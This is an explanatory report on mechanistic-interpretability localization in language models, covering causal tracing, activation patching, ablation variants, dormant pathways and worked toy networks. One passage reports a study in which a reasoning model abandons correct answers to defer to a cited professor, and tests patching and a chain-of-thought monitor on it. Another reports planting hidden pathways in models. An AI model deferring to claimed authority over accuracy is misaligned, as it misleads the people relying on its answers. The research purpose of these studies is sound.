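# Whether localization methods find where a behaviour lives or only where it is easiest to break

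## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks. One of its tasks is localization, which means finding the parts of a model that are responsible for a particular behaviour. The result is usually a short list of "critical components", perhaps a dozen attention heads or a few layers. Researchers have made such lists for factual recall, grammar, truthfulness and small reasoning tasks. They use the lists to explain models and to decide where to change them.

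A researcher might report that when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", it gets from the landmark to the city in layer 5. This could mean that the model cannot produce "Paris" without layer 5, or that layer 5 is enough to produce it. It could mean that layer 5 holds something about the Eiffel Tower in particular, rather than something every sentence about a city needs. Or it could mean only that altering layer 5 is an effective way to change the answer. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and testing them requires different experiments.

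### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At every token position this vector passes up through a stack of layers, and researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Both work by computing an update and adding it to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of localization and steering methods, write this in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation for simplicity:

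x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer and x_next is the stream as it leaves. Because each layer adds to the stream, the final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every block. This makes localization look feasible, since an experimenter can remove or replace one term in the sum and see how the answer changes. But later blocks compute their updates from the stream that earlier blocks have altered, so removing one term also changes the terms after it.

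An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and these are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream. In the example, the model predicts the next word at the position of "in", but the words that identify the landmark come earlier. Any information the model computes from "Eiffel Tower" therefore has to reach the last position through attention heads.

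An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. Each neuron has incoming weights, which determine what it responds to, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mostly route and combine information across positions, whereas MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions, which are particular combinations of neurons or of stream coordinates. Newer models use variants such as gated MLPs, which change the computation inside the block but still add its output to the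 stream.

A behaviour can be located in a model's weights or in its activations. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every prompt, while the model computes new activations each time. "The fact is in the MLP block of layer 5" can therefore refer to that block's activation at the word "Tower" on one prompt, or to the matrices that produced it. Most localization experiments change activations, whereas model editing changes weights and so affects the computation on every prompt.

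The model turns the final vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Experimenters commonly measure a behaviour by its margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of an alternative. Here the margin is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", so it is positive when the model gives "Paris" the higher score.

### Four claims that "the fact is here" can make

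In this report, a component is any part of the model that an experimenter can isolate and change, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, a direction or a weight. Tests of a component usually compare a run on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, with a run on a corrupted prompt, a matched or damaged version that does not. For example, if the behaviour is answering "Paris", the clean prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt could replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

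A component is *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when an experimenter removes it. The same definition applies to a set of components removed together. "Remove" is ambiguous because a network has no natural empty state, so the experimenter must replace the component's output with some other value, whether zero, an average, or the value from another prompt.

A component is *sufficient* if supplying it produces the behaviour in a stated context. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only that component is active, but the test they describe is much easier to pass. It copies the component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, where the rest of the network is still working and may supply much of what the answer needs.

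Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. (Activation patching means copying a component's activation from one run into another.) *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested for both in models that answer questions about images. The experiment replaced the image with a plain grey one, then copied the activations of selected components back from the run with the original image. When those components related to a country, one reasoning step away from the capital that the question asked for, the copying recovered about 85% of the answers. Yet the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses both words for the effects of activating and suppressing features, but cautions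 that they do not carry their strict logical meaning there.

A component is *content-specific* if its activation varies with the fact or task in question and the output depends on that variation. A prompt about a landmark carries several kinds of information, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of second prompt determines which kind an experiment can detect. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation finds the components that deal with language, while patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds those that deal with the landmark. The second comparison misses any component that does the same job for both landmarks, such as one that prepares the model to name a place, even if the answer relies heavily on it.

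Last, a component is an *intervention point* if changing it alters the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour normally arises there. This is the weakest of the four claims, but often the useful one for someone who only wants to change a model. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) is unusually careful to separate it from the others. The paper studies models that lose performance when they have to combine skills, and an intervention that hides one skill from the block for another. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the intervention gained 44.2 points when it covered all layers and 39.4 when it covered only the first third. The paper says these results show where the intervention works but leave open where the unmodified model's loss of performance originates, so they do not establish that the problem starts in the early layers. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that even an experimentally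 confirmed mechanism does not automatically offer reliable control of the behaviour.

### A network small enough to check

In a real model nobody knows the true answer in advance, so it is hard to say which of the four claims a method has got right. An invented network with four units makes the differences easy to see. It is an illustration only, and far simpler than any transformer. Its margin is

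m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5

and the network gives the fact, "Paris", when m is above zero. On the clean prompt all four units have the value 1, so m = 1 × min(1, 2) − 0.5 = 0.5. On the corrupted prompt h1, h2 and h4 fall to 0 while h3 stays at 1, so m = 1 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

In the formula, units h1 and h2 carry the fact redundantly. Each responds to the Eiffel Tower, and either one alone brings the sum to its cap of 1, so the second adds nothing. Unit h3 multiplies everything, so the fact is lost without it. But h3 has the same value on every prompt and therefore holds no information about the Eiffel Tower; it is closer to a general "name a place" switch. Unit h4 correlates perfectly with the fact but does not appear in the formula.

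| Unit | Clean value | Corrupted value | Necessary | Sufficient in the corrupted run | Content-specific | Intervention point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | Only as a pair with h2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | Only as a pair with h1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| h4 | 1 | 0 | No | No | No, because its variation has no effect | No |

Some of these entries depend on the exact wording of the claim. Unit h1 is sufficient in the corrupted run only because h3 is already at 1 there. The strict definition requires all other units to be off, and h1 alone then gives −0.5. Units h1 and h3 together produce the fact, as do h2 and h3. Unit h3 is an intervention point only for removing the answer. Setting it to 0 destroys the answer on the clean prompt, but no value of h3 creates the answer on the corrupted prompt, because h3 would be multiplying zero.

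Changing the constant in the formula from −0.5 to +0.5 would also make the network output "Paris" on the corrupted prompt, because the margin would become 0.5. The edit would succeed on this prompt even though the constant has nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower, but it would fail when tested on other landmarks.

The redundancy of h1 and h2 is the feature most likely to mislead an experimenter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation that interpretability researchers take for granted, which defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When two causes are present and each is enough alone, neither meets that definition. Philosophers have long studied such cases, which they call overdetermination. Mueller concludes that experiments that change one component at a time will systematically miss these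 causes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same structures as logic gates, with h1 and h2 forming an OR gate whose output enters an AND gate with h3. They expect real transformers to contain AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where backup heads can do the same work.

How much this matters in practice varies. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions between two components remain nearly invisible when an experimenter patches one at a time. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible. They then measured how strongly two heads interact in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its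 usual size. One-at-a-time results therefore carry over well for that pair, although they would be worthless for h1 and h2. An experimenter has to change both components at once to tell which situation applies.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The four claims are about what is true of a component. To assess what kind of evidence can support them, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next.

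The lowest level is association, which means that a component's activation correlates with the behaviour. An experimenter can test for this by running the model normally and recording its activations. In the Eiffel Tower example, they might find that a neuron in layer 5 is active whenever the model answers "Paris". Association doesn't guarantee that the component helps produce the behaviour, as unit h4 in the toy network predicts the answer without error but plays no part in producing it.

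Next, an intervention tests whether changing the component changes the behaviour. The experimenter sets the component's activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run. The result is usually an average, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes explicit that this average is over a particular population of tests, defined by the prompts, components and replacement values used. It supports a claim such as "replacing this activation lowers the margin on prompts of this type".

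The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case that has already happened. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that has processed "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answered "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have answered on that same run if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions that explain the run, make the change, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. In their view, ordinary activation patching performs only the second step.

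Under the heading "Sufficient ≠ Necessary", Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to a common pattern of reasoning, in which a paper shows that intervening on a set of components S changes a behaviour and then describes S as the mechanism for that behaviour. The experiment shows only that the model's outputs, averaged over the tested prompts, differ when S is changed. Calling S "the mechanism" also implies that S was necessary, so that the output on a given prompt would have been different without it, and that no other set would have served equally well. The toy network is a counterexample to both claims. Supplying h1 in the corrupted run brings the fact back, but the network does not need h1 on the clean prompt, and h2 would have done just as well. As a remedy, they endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean.

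Joshi and colleagues hold that calling a component necessary on a particular prompt is a counterfactual claim, which requires a structural model of the system beyond what patching provides. This requirement seems too demanding for a trained network. In medicine or economics, nobody can rerun the past, and the main obstacle is unobserved background conditions, but a language model has hardly any of these. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, treats the network's computation graph as its causal graph, in which the outside conditions determine every internal value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats the layers and attention mechanisms as deterministic functions. If so, the experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the component set to zero and see what would have happened.

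The objection still holds in part. "Without this component" has no single meaning until someone specifies the replacement value and whether later components may react to the change or must stay as they were. Different choices can give different answers on the same prompt. A result for one prompt also doesn't show what would happen on another, or whether a different set of components could have produced the same behaviour.

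Papers often use stronger wording than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the level of the method with the level the wording suggests. They counted "stores", "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% were open to a stronger reading than the method supports, or 47.0% if some conventional phrases are read more leniently. Seven models that graded the claims independently agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. It also measures only wording, not whether the findings are correct. Lin and Liu (2026), whose paper has the same short title, *Position*, checked ten papers for a section setting out the assumptions behind their causal claims and found none. Two human coders also found none in a sample of 30.

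Contrastive selection, one of the four localization methods in common use, picks the components whose activations differ most between two sets of prompts. It shows only an association between those components and the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues do not classify the method by name, but they place any method that only computes statistics from normal runs at the level of association. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about choosing components by the size of their activations. Because a later layer may cancel a large activation, they recommend the technique as a first screen before more rigorous tests.

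Gradient attribution is harder to classify. It estimates a component's importance from the slope of the margin without changing anything, so Joshi and colleagues class it as association. Zhang and colleagues call the same scores "fast, first-order proxies for intervention effects", which seems more accurate, because a slope is the effect of a very small intervention divided by its size. Gradients therefore carry causal information about small changes, but they give only an estimate, possibly a bad one, of the effect of removing a component entirely.

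Causal tracing and ablation both intervene on a model by changing its activations and observing the result. Causal tracing tests sufficiency by restoring clean activations in a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour recovers. Ablation removes a component from an intact run to see whether the behaviour is lost, which tests necessity. In a network structured like the toy example, the two methods can identify entirely different units.

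## Causal tracing: restoring activations in a damaged run

In causal tracing, an experimenter scrambles part of the prompt so that the model loses its answer, then restores internal activations from an undamaged run to see which ones bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT models store facts.

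### The three runs

One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Tracing this fact takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The other words stay intact, so the model can still tell that the sentence needs a place, but it has lost much of the information about which building is meant. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
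3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, except that at one token position and one layer the experimenter overwrites the activation with its saved clean value. Later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and damaged activations.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that the restored activation brings back:

effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, clean activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

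Some facts have more probability to recover than others. To compare them, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide the effect by the total loss:

fractional effect = effect / [P(Seattle | clean prompt) − P(Seattle | noised subject)]

A value of 0 means the restoration did nothing, and 1 means it fully recovered the answer's original probability. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.5 would have a fractional effect of 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps this effect across the model.

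The restored activation can be the whole residual stream at one position or the output of a single MLP or attention block, which is only one term in the stream. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one block's output usually had a negligible effect, and they concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored block outputs in ten adjacent layers at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window, so a peak at layer 17 shows the effect of restoring all ten layers.

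### What the method found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. Adding noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from about 27% to 8.5%.

Restoring activations worked best at two sites. One was the last position of the prompt, in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at that token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. Restoring a window of MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring a window of attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

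Meng and colleagues also tested what the MLP blocks contribute by restoring the stream at a low layer while holding all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restoration lost its effect. When they restored the stream at a higher layer, holding the MLP outputs fixed made little difference. Holding attention outputs fixed produced no such contrast between low and high layers. The recovery therefore depends on something the middle MLP blocks do with the clean subject. This is evidence that those blocks are necessary, but only for the recovery inside the damaged run.

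They proposed from these results that the MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the stream at its last token. Attention heads in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. To test this, they rewrote facts in the weights of a single MLP block. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit.

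Meng and colleagues also found the two sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which used a gradient approximation of patching, found them in every text-only model it tested. It also tested LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model. When these models received the subject as an image, only the late site was active, which suggests that they could not use the underlying language model's early pathway.

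The best place to restore activations also varies between facts, which the averages obscure. When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the clean value, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. Some of that gap comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, but individual traces show real exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last token had little effect.

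### What a successful restoration shows

The four-unit network from the previous section has the margin m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5. The corruption lowers h1, h2 and h4 to 0 and leaves h3 at 1. The middle column of the table gives the margin after each restoration, and the last column gives the margin when the corruption also sets h3 to 0.

| Restored | Margin when h3 stays at 1 | Margin when h3 also falls to 0 |
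|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| h1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| h4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| h1 and h3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the original corruption, restoring either h1 or h2 alone recovers the full margin, a fractional effect of 1. Restoring h3 or h4 recovers nothing. Tracing thus finds the two units that carry the fact and correctly excludes h4. But h1 and h2 get perfect scores even though neither is necessary on its own. The unit h3 is necessary but scores zero, because its clean and corrupted values are the same.

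A high tracing effect shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a particular damaged run. It does not show whether the intact model needs that activation. The method also cannot detect components that have the same value in the clean and damaged runs.

The last column shows a different kind of miss, in which restoring h1 and h3 together still recovers the fact, but restoring any single unit has no effect because each depends on another that is still damaged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that a clean value may be incompatible with its corrupted surroundings, and recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated activations.

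Even a full recovery does not identify the layer that computed the relevant information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored activation already reflects clean versions of everything earlier that fed into it. If restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brings back the answer, layer 15 may have computed something important, or it may have passed on what layer 6 computed. Meng and colleagues therefore needed the separate experiment with fixed MLP outputs.

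### How the corruption, the metric and the window change the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied three choices in the method and found that each could change which components look important.

They first compared noise with token replacement, in which the experimenter swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, but the peak was much less visible with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. Meng and colleagues had reported that their results were robust to the type of corruption, but they had tried only other kinds of noise or noise on an additional token.

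Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the whole margin after token replacement, but only about half after noise.

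Another, less worrying explanation for the higher peak in factual recall is that noise removes everything the model knows about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum removes only what distinguishes the two. A restoration after noise can therefore score well by supplying general information common to any landmark. On either explanation, part of the peak under noise is not specific to the fact. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

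The evidence that recall happens at the last subject token depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP activations across all layers, and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. When they damaged the run by replacing tokens, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by the margin. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by the margin.

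Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. In the task with two names, replacement left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03, so no restoration could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, one of two heads known to oppose the correct name went undetected, although it was detectable using the margin.

Window size matters because layers interact. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring all the layers in a window together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. Under noise, restoring them together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times higher for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that several layers jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, as h1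 and h3 do under the harsher corruption. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. The evidence from GPT-2 XL therefore favours a broad band of middle layers over any particular layer.

They recommend using token replacement where possible, measuring the margin, trying single layers before windows, and varying which tokens to corrupt. In the task with two names, corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique.

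### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

So far each restoration has replaced a whole activation. A feature may occupy only one direction within it, and researchers often patch that direction alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the right output through a route the model does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, here labelled a, b and c, with the values a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is 2b + c. Unit c carries x to the output. Unit a also holds x but has no connection to the output. Unit b could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

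Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Changing c to 5 makes the output 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between a and b gives the same output. The two runs differ by 4 in a and not at all in b, and the patch splits this difference equally, raising each unit by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works without changing c because the difference in a, which has no effect on the output, is used to activate b, which is normally off.

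Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The model has to keep track of which name came first, and earlier work had found that attention heads pass this information on with little contribution from the MLP block in layer 8. They searched that block with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. Patching the direction it found reduced the margin between the names by 46.7%. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that, like unit a, the block's output weights map to zero. Without that part the reduction was 13.5%, and replacing the block's entire activation increased the margin by 8%. For a direction in the residual stream, the reductions in the three corresponding tests were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that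 the model on average prefers the other name. The search even found an effective direction after they had replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

Causal tracing of whole blocks would have avoided this error, because patching the full MLP activation did not reduce the margin. The risk comes from searching many directions for one that works. Lin and Liu point out that patching papers rely on, but rarely state, the assumption that the model has no dormant parallel pathways.

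In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons. They argue that testing a direction by removing its ignored part also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, even the direction of c, which Makelov and colleagues treat as correct, has an ignored part, because raising c by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed this part and patched along what remained, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

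That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the code that Makelov and colleagues used stretches the remainder back to length 1. In this network, the stretching removes the loss entirely, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The rescaled test doesn't catch the misleading direction either, because that direction leaves the same remainder. The hidden layer has only one direction that affects the output, so the network is too small to show whether the test works.

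Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. The patch in layer 8 made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since a margin can shrink by half without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still large for one component, because three such components together could change the answer. They had also reported the illusion in factual recall, where they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction fitted to one pair may only return the answer it was trained to return. This objection does not apply to the task with two names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

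The two groups agree on where the information about name order is. Wu and colleagues could switch the name in about 70% of cases by patching one direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and in about 4% by patching the MLP block. Both figures are close to the earlier results. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, neither group concludes that the MLP block normally carries this information.

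Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, later measured how often patches depend on abnormal routes by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed off on all the normal prompts, and Liu and Chen could disable them to see which patches relied on them. When the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on a gendered-pronoun task came mainly through the pathways.

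In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful patches on subject–verb agreement did so when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that normally carry the signal. Their detector is unreliable for pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the low figures do not rule those out. Still, the results suggest that a search will use an abnormal route if a strong one exists, and that routes the detector can find are uncommon in most of the models tested.

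### A behaviour with no compact site

Patching can also fail to locate a behaviour that is easy to observe. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the statement but switched to the professor's answer with it.

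They copied activations from the run without the statement into the run with it, and measured how much of the margin for the correct answer came back:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

This is the fractional tracing effect, calculated with margins instead of probabilities and limited to values between 0 and 1. They also ran the patches on questions where the model had ignored the professor. If a patch restores the margin just as much on those questions, its effect is not specific to the model's deference to authority.

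None of seven patching tests established that restoration was greater on questions where the model had changed its answer. The most promising test scanned six layers and 24 token positions on 33 such questions and 33 matched controls, and found sites that seemed to separate the two groups. The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues patched the selected sites together, and when they tested sites on questions not used to choose them. Without these follow-up tests, the scan could have been mistaken for a successful localization.

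The behaviour was easy to detect without looking inside the model. A GPT-5.4 monitor given the question, the model's reasoning, its answer and the answer key correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample. A simple rule based only on the final answer did the same, so the monitor's success gives no evidence about the mechanism.

Li and colleagues say that the deference may be spread through the model, or that it may have a compact source that their methods are too limited to find. The toy network with the harsher corruption shows how a scan could miss such a source. Restoring units h1 and h3 together is enough to recover the fact there, but a scan that restores one unit at a time gives both a score of zero, so neither would be selected for a joint test.

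## Ablation: removing components and measuring the loss

Ablation removes a component from an intact run to test whether it is necessary, whereas causal tracing restores components in a damaged run. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. Some researchers have proposed it as the gold standard of evidence about a network's mechanisms, but its results can mislead. Removing a component can destroy the answer even if the component holds nothing about the fact, and may do little harm even if the component normally supplies the fact.

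### What takes the component's place

What the model loses depends on the value that replaces the component's activation.

- *Zero ablation* writes zeros. The model loses everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt.
- *Mean ablation* writes the component's average over a set of prompts. The constant part stays and only the variation between prompts goes.
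- *Resample ablation* writes the component's value from another prompt, picked at random. The value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong prompt.
- *Optimal ablation*, a proposal by Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, writes the single constant that does the least harm on average over the task.

The four-unit network's margin is m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5. The table gives this margin on the Eiffel Tower prompt, where every unit is 1 and the intact margin is 0.5. The replacement values come from that prompt and the Colosseum prompt. On the Colosseum prompt, h3 is still 1 and the other units are 0.

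| Removed | Zero | Mean of the two prompts | Value from the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h1 and h2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zeroing h3 destroys the answer, but resampling it changes nothing because h3 has the same value on both prompts. Both results are correct, since h3 is necessary but not content-specific. Removing h1 alone has no effect under any method, and only removing h1 and h2 together shows that the network depends on the pair.

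Mean ablation does not detect even that. The two averages of 0.5 add up to 1, so the network still answers "Paris". It would also answer "Paris" for the Colosseum, but an experimenter who measures only Eiffel Tower prompts would not notice. The result can also depend on the choice of reference prompts. If the averages came from a hundred landmarks instead of two, each would be 0.01 and the margin would fall to −0.48.

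Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value does harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component held about the prompt. *Spoofing* is harm from the new value itself, which can make later components treat the prompt as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training. Suppose an experimenter resamples h1 on the Colosseum prompt and draws its Eiffel Tower value, 1. The network then wrongly answers "Paris". Fixing h1 at 0 would leave the answers to both prompts unchanged, so the network did not need h1 and the error is entirely spoofing. Causal tracing uses the same intervention to restore an answer.

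Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. It replaces the component's activation with

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(model with the component set to a, intact model)

where L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose their replacement without regard to the current prompt, so each amounts to using one constant or a random mixture of constants. A mixture cannot have a lower average loss than the best constant. Any damage these methods do beyond that of optimal ablation is therefore spoofing.

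For GPT-2 small on the task with two names, this excess made up most of the damage. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. No formula gives the optimal constant, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

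The method measures only whether a component carries information about the prompt. The optimal constant for h3 is 1, which reproduces the intact network exactly, so h3 gets an importance of zero even though the network cannot do without its output.

Zero ablation can overstate a component's importance. Every component reads from the same residual stream, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to a task can still disturb later ones that matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining a model's performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

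### Neurons that matter to every answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons in a real model that behave like h3. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options labelled A and B. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers, mostly by how much zeroing each one hurt, then zeroed all 12 at the last position of the prompt. The margin between the two letters fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged.

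The group of neurons also passed other common checks. The effects of single neurons added up almost exactly to the effects of larger subsets, and the pattern held when Yavuz reworded the questions. Zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin moved by 1% or less. The neurons' activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on regardless of the question. Questions about France and Sweden produce almost the same values, so there is no evidence that the neurons store information about Paris. The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than most.

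A few neurons can be necessary for everything a larger model does. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins the model. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them one after another, starting with those that changed most. As they did so, they tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (a perfect model would score 1). The sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. The scores of three models with 70 billion parameters or more fell to zero on all seven benchmarks tested, which ranged from coding to factual questions.

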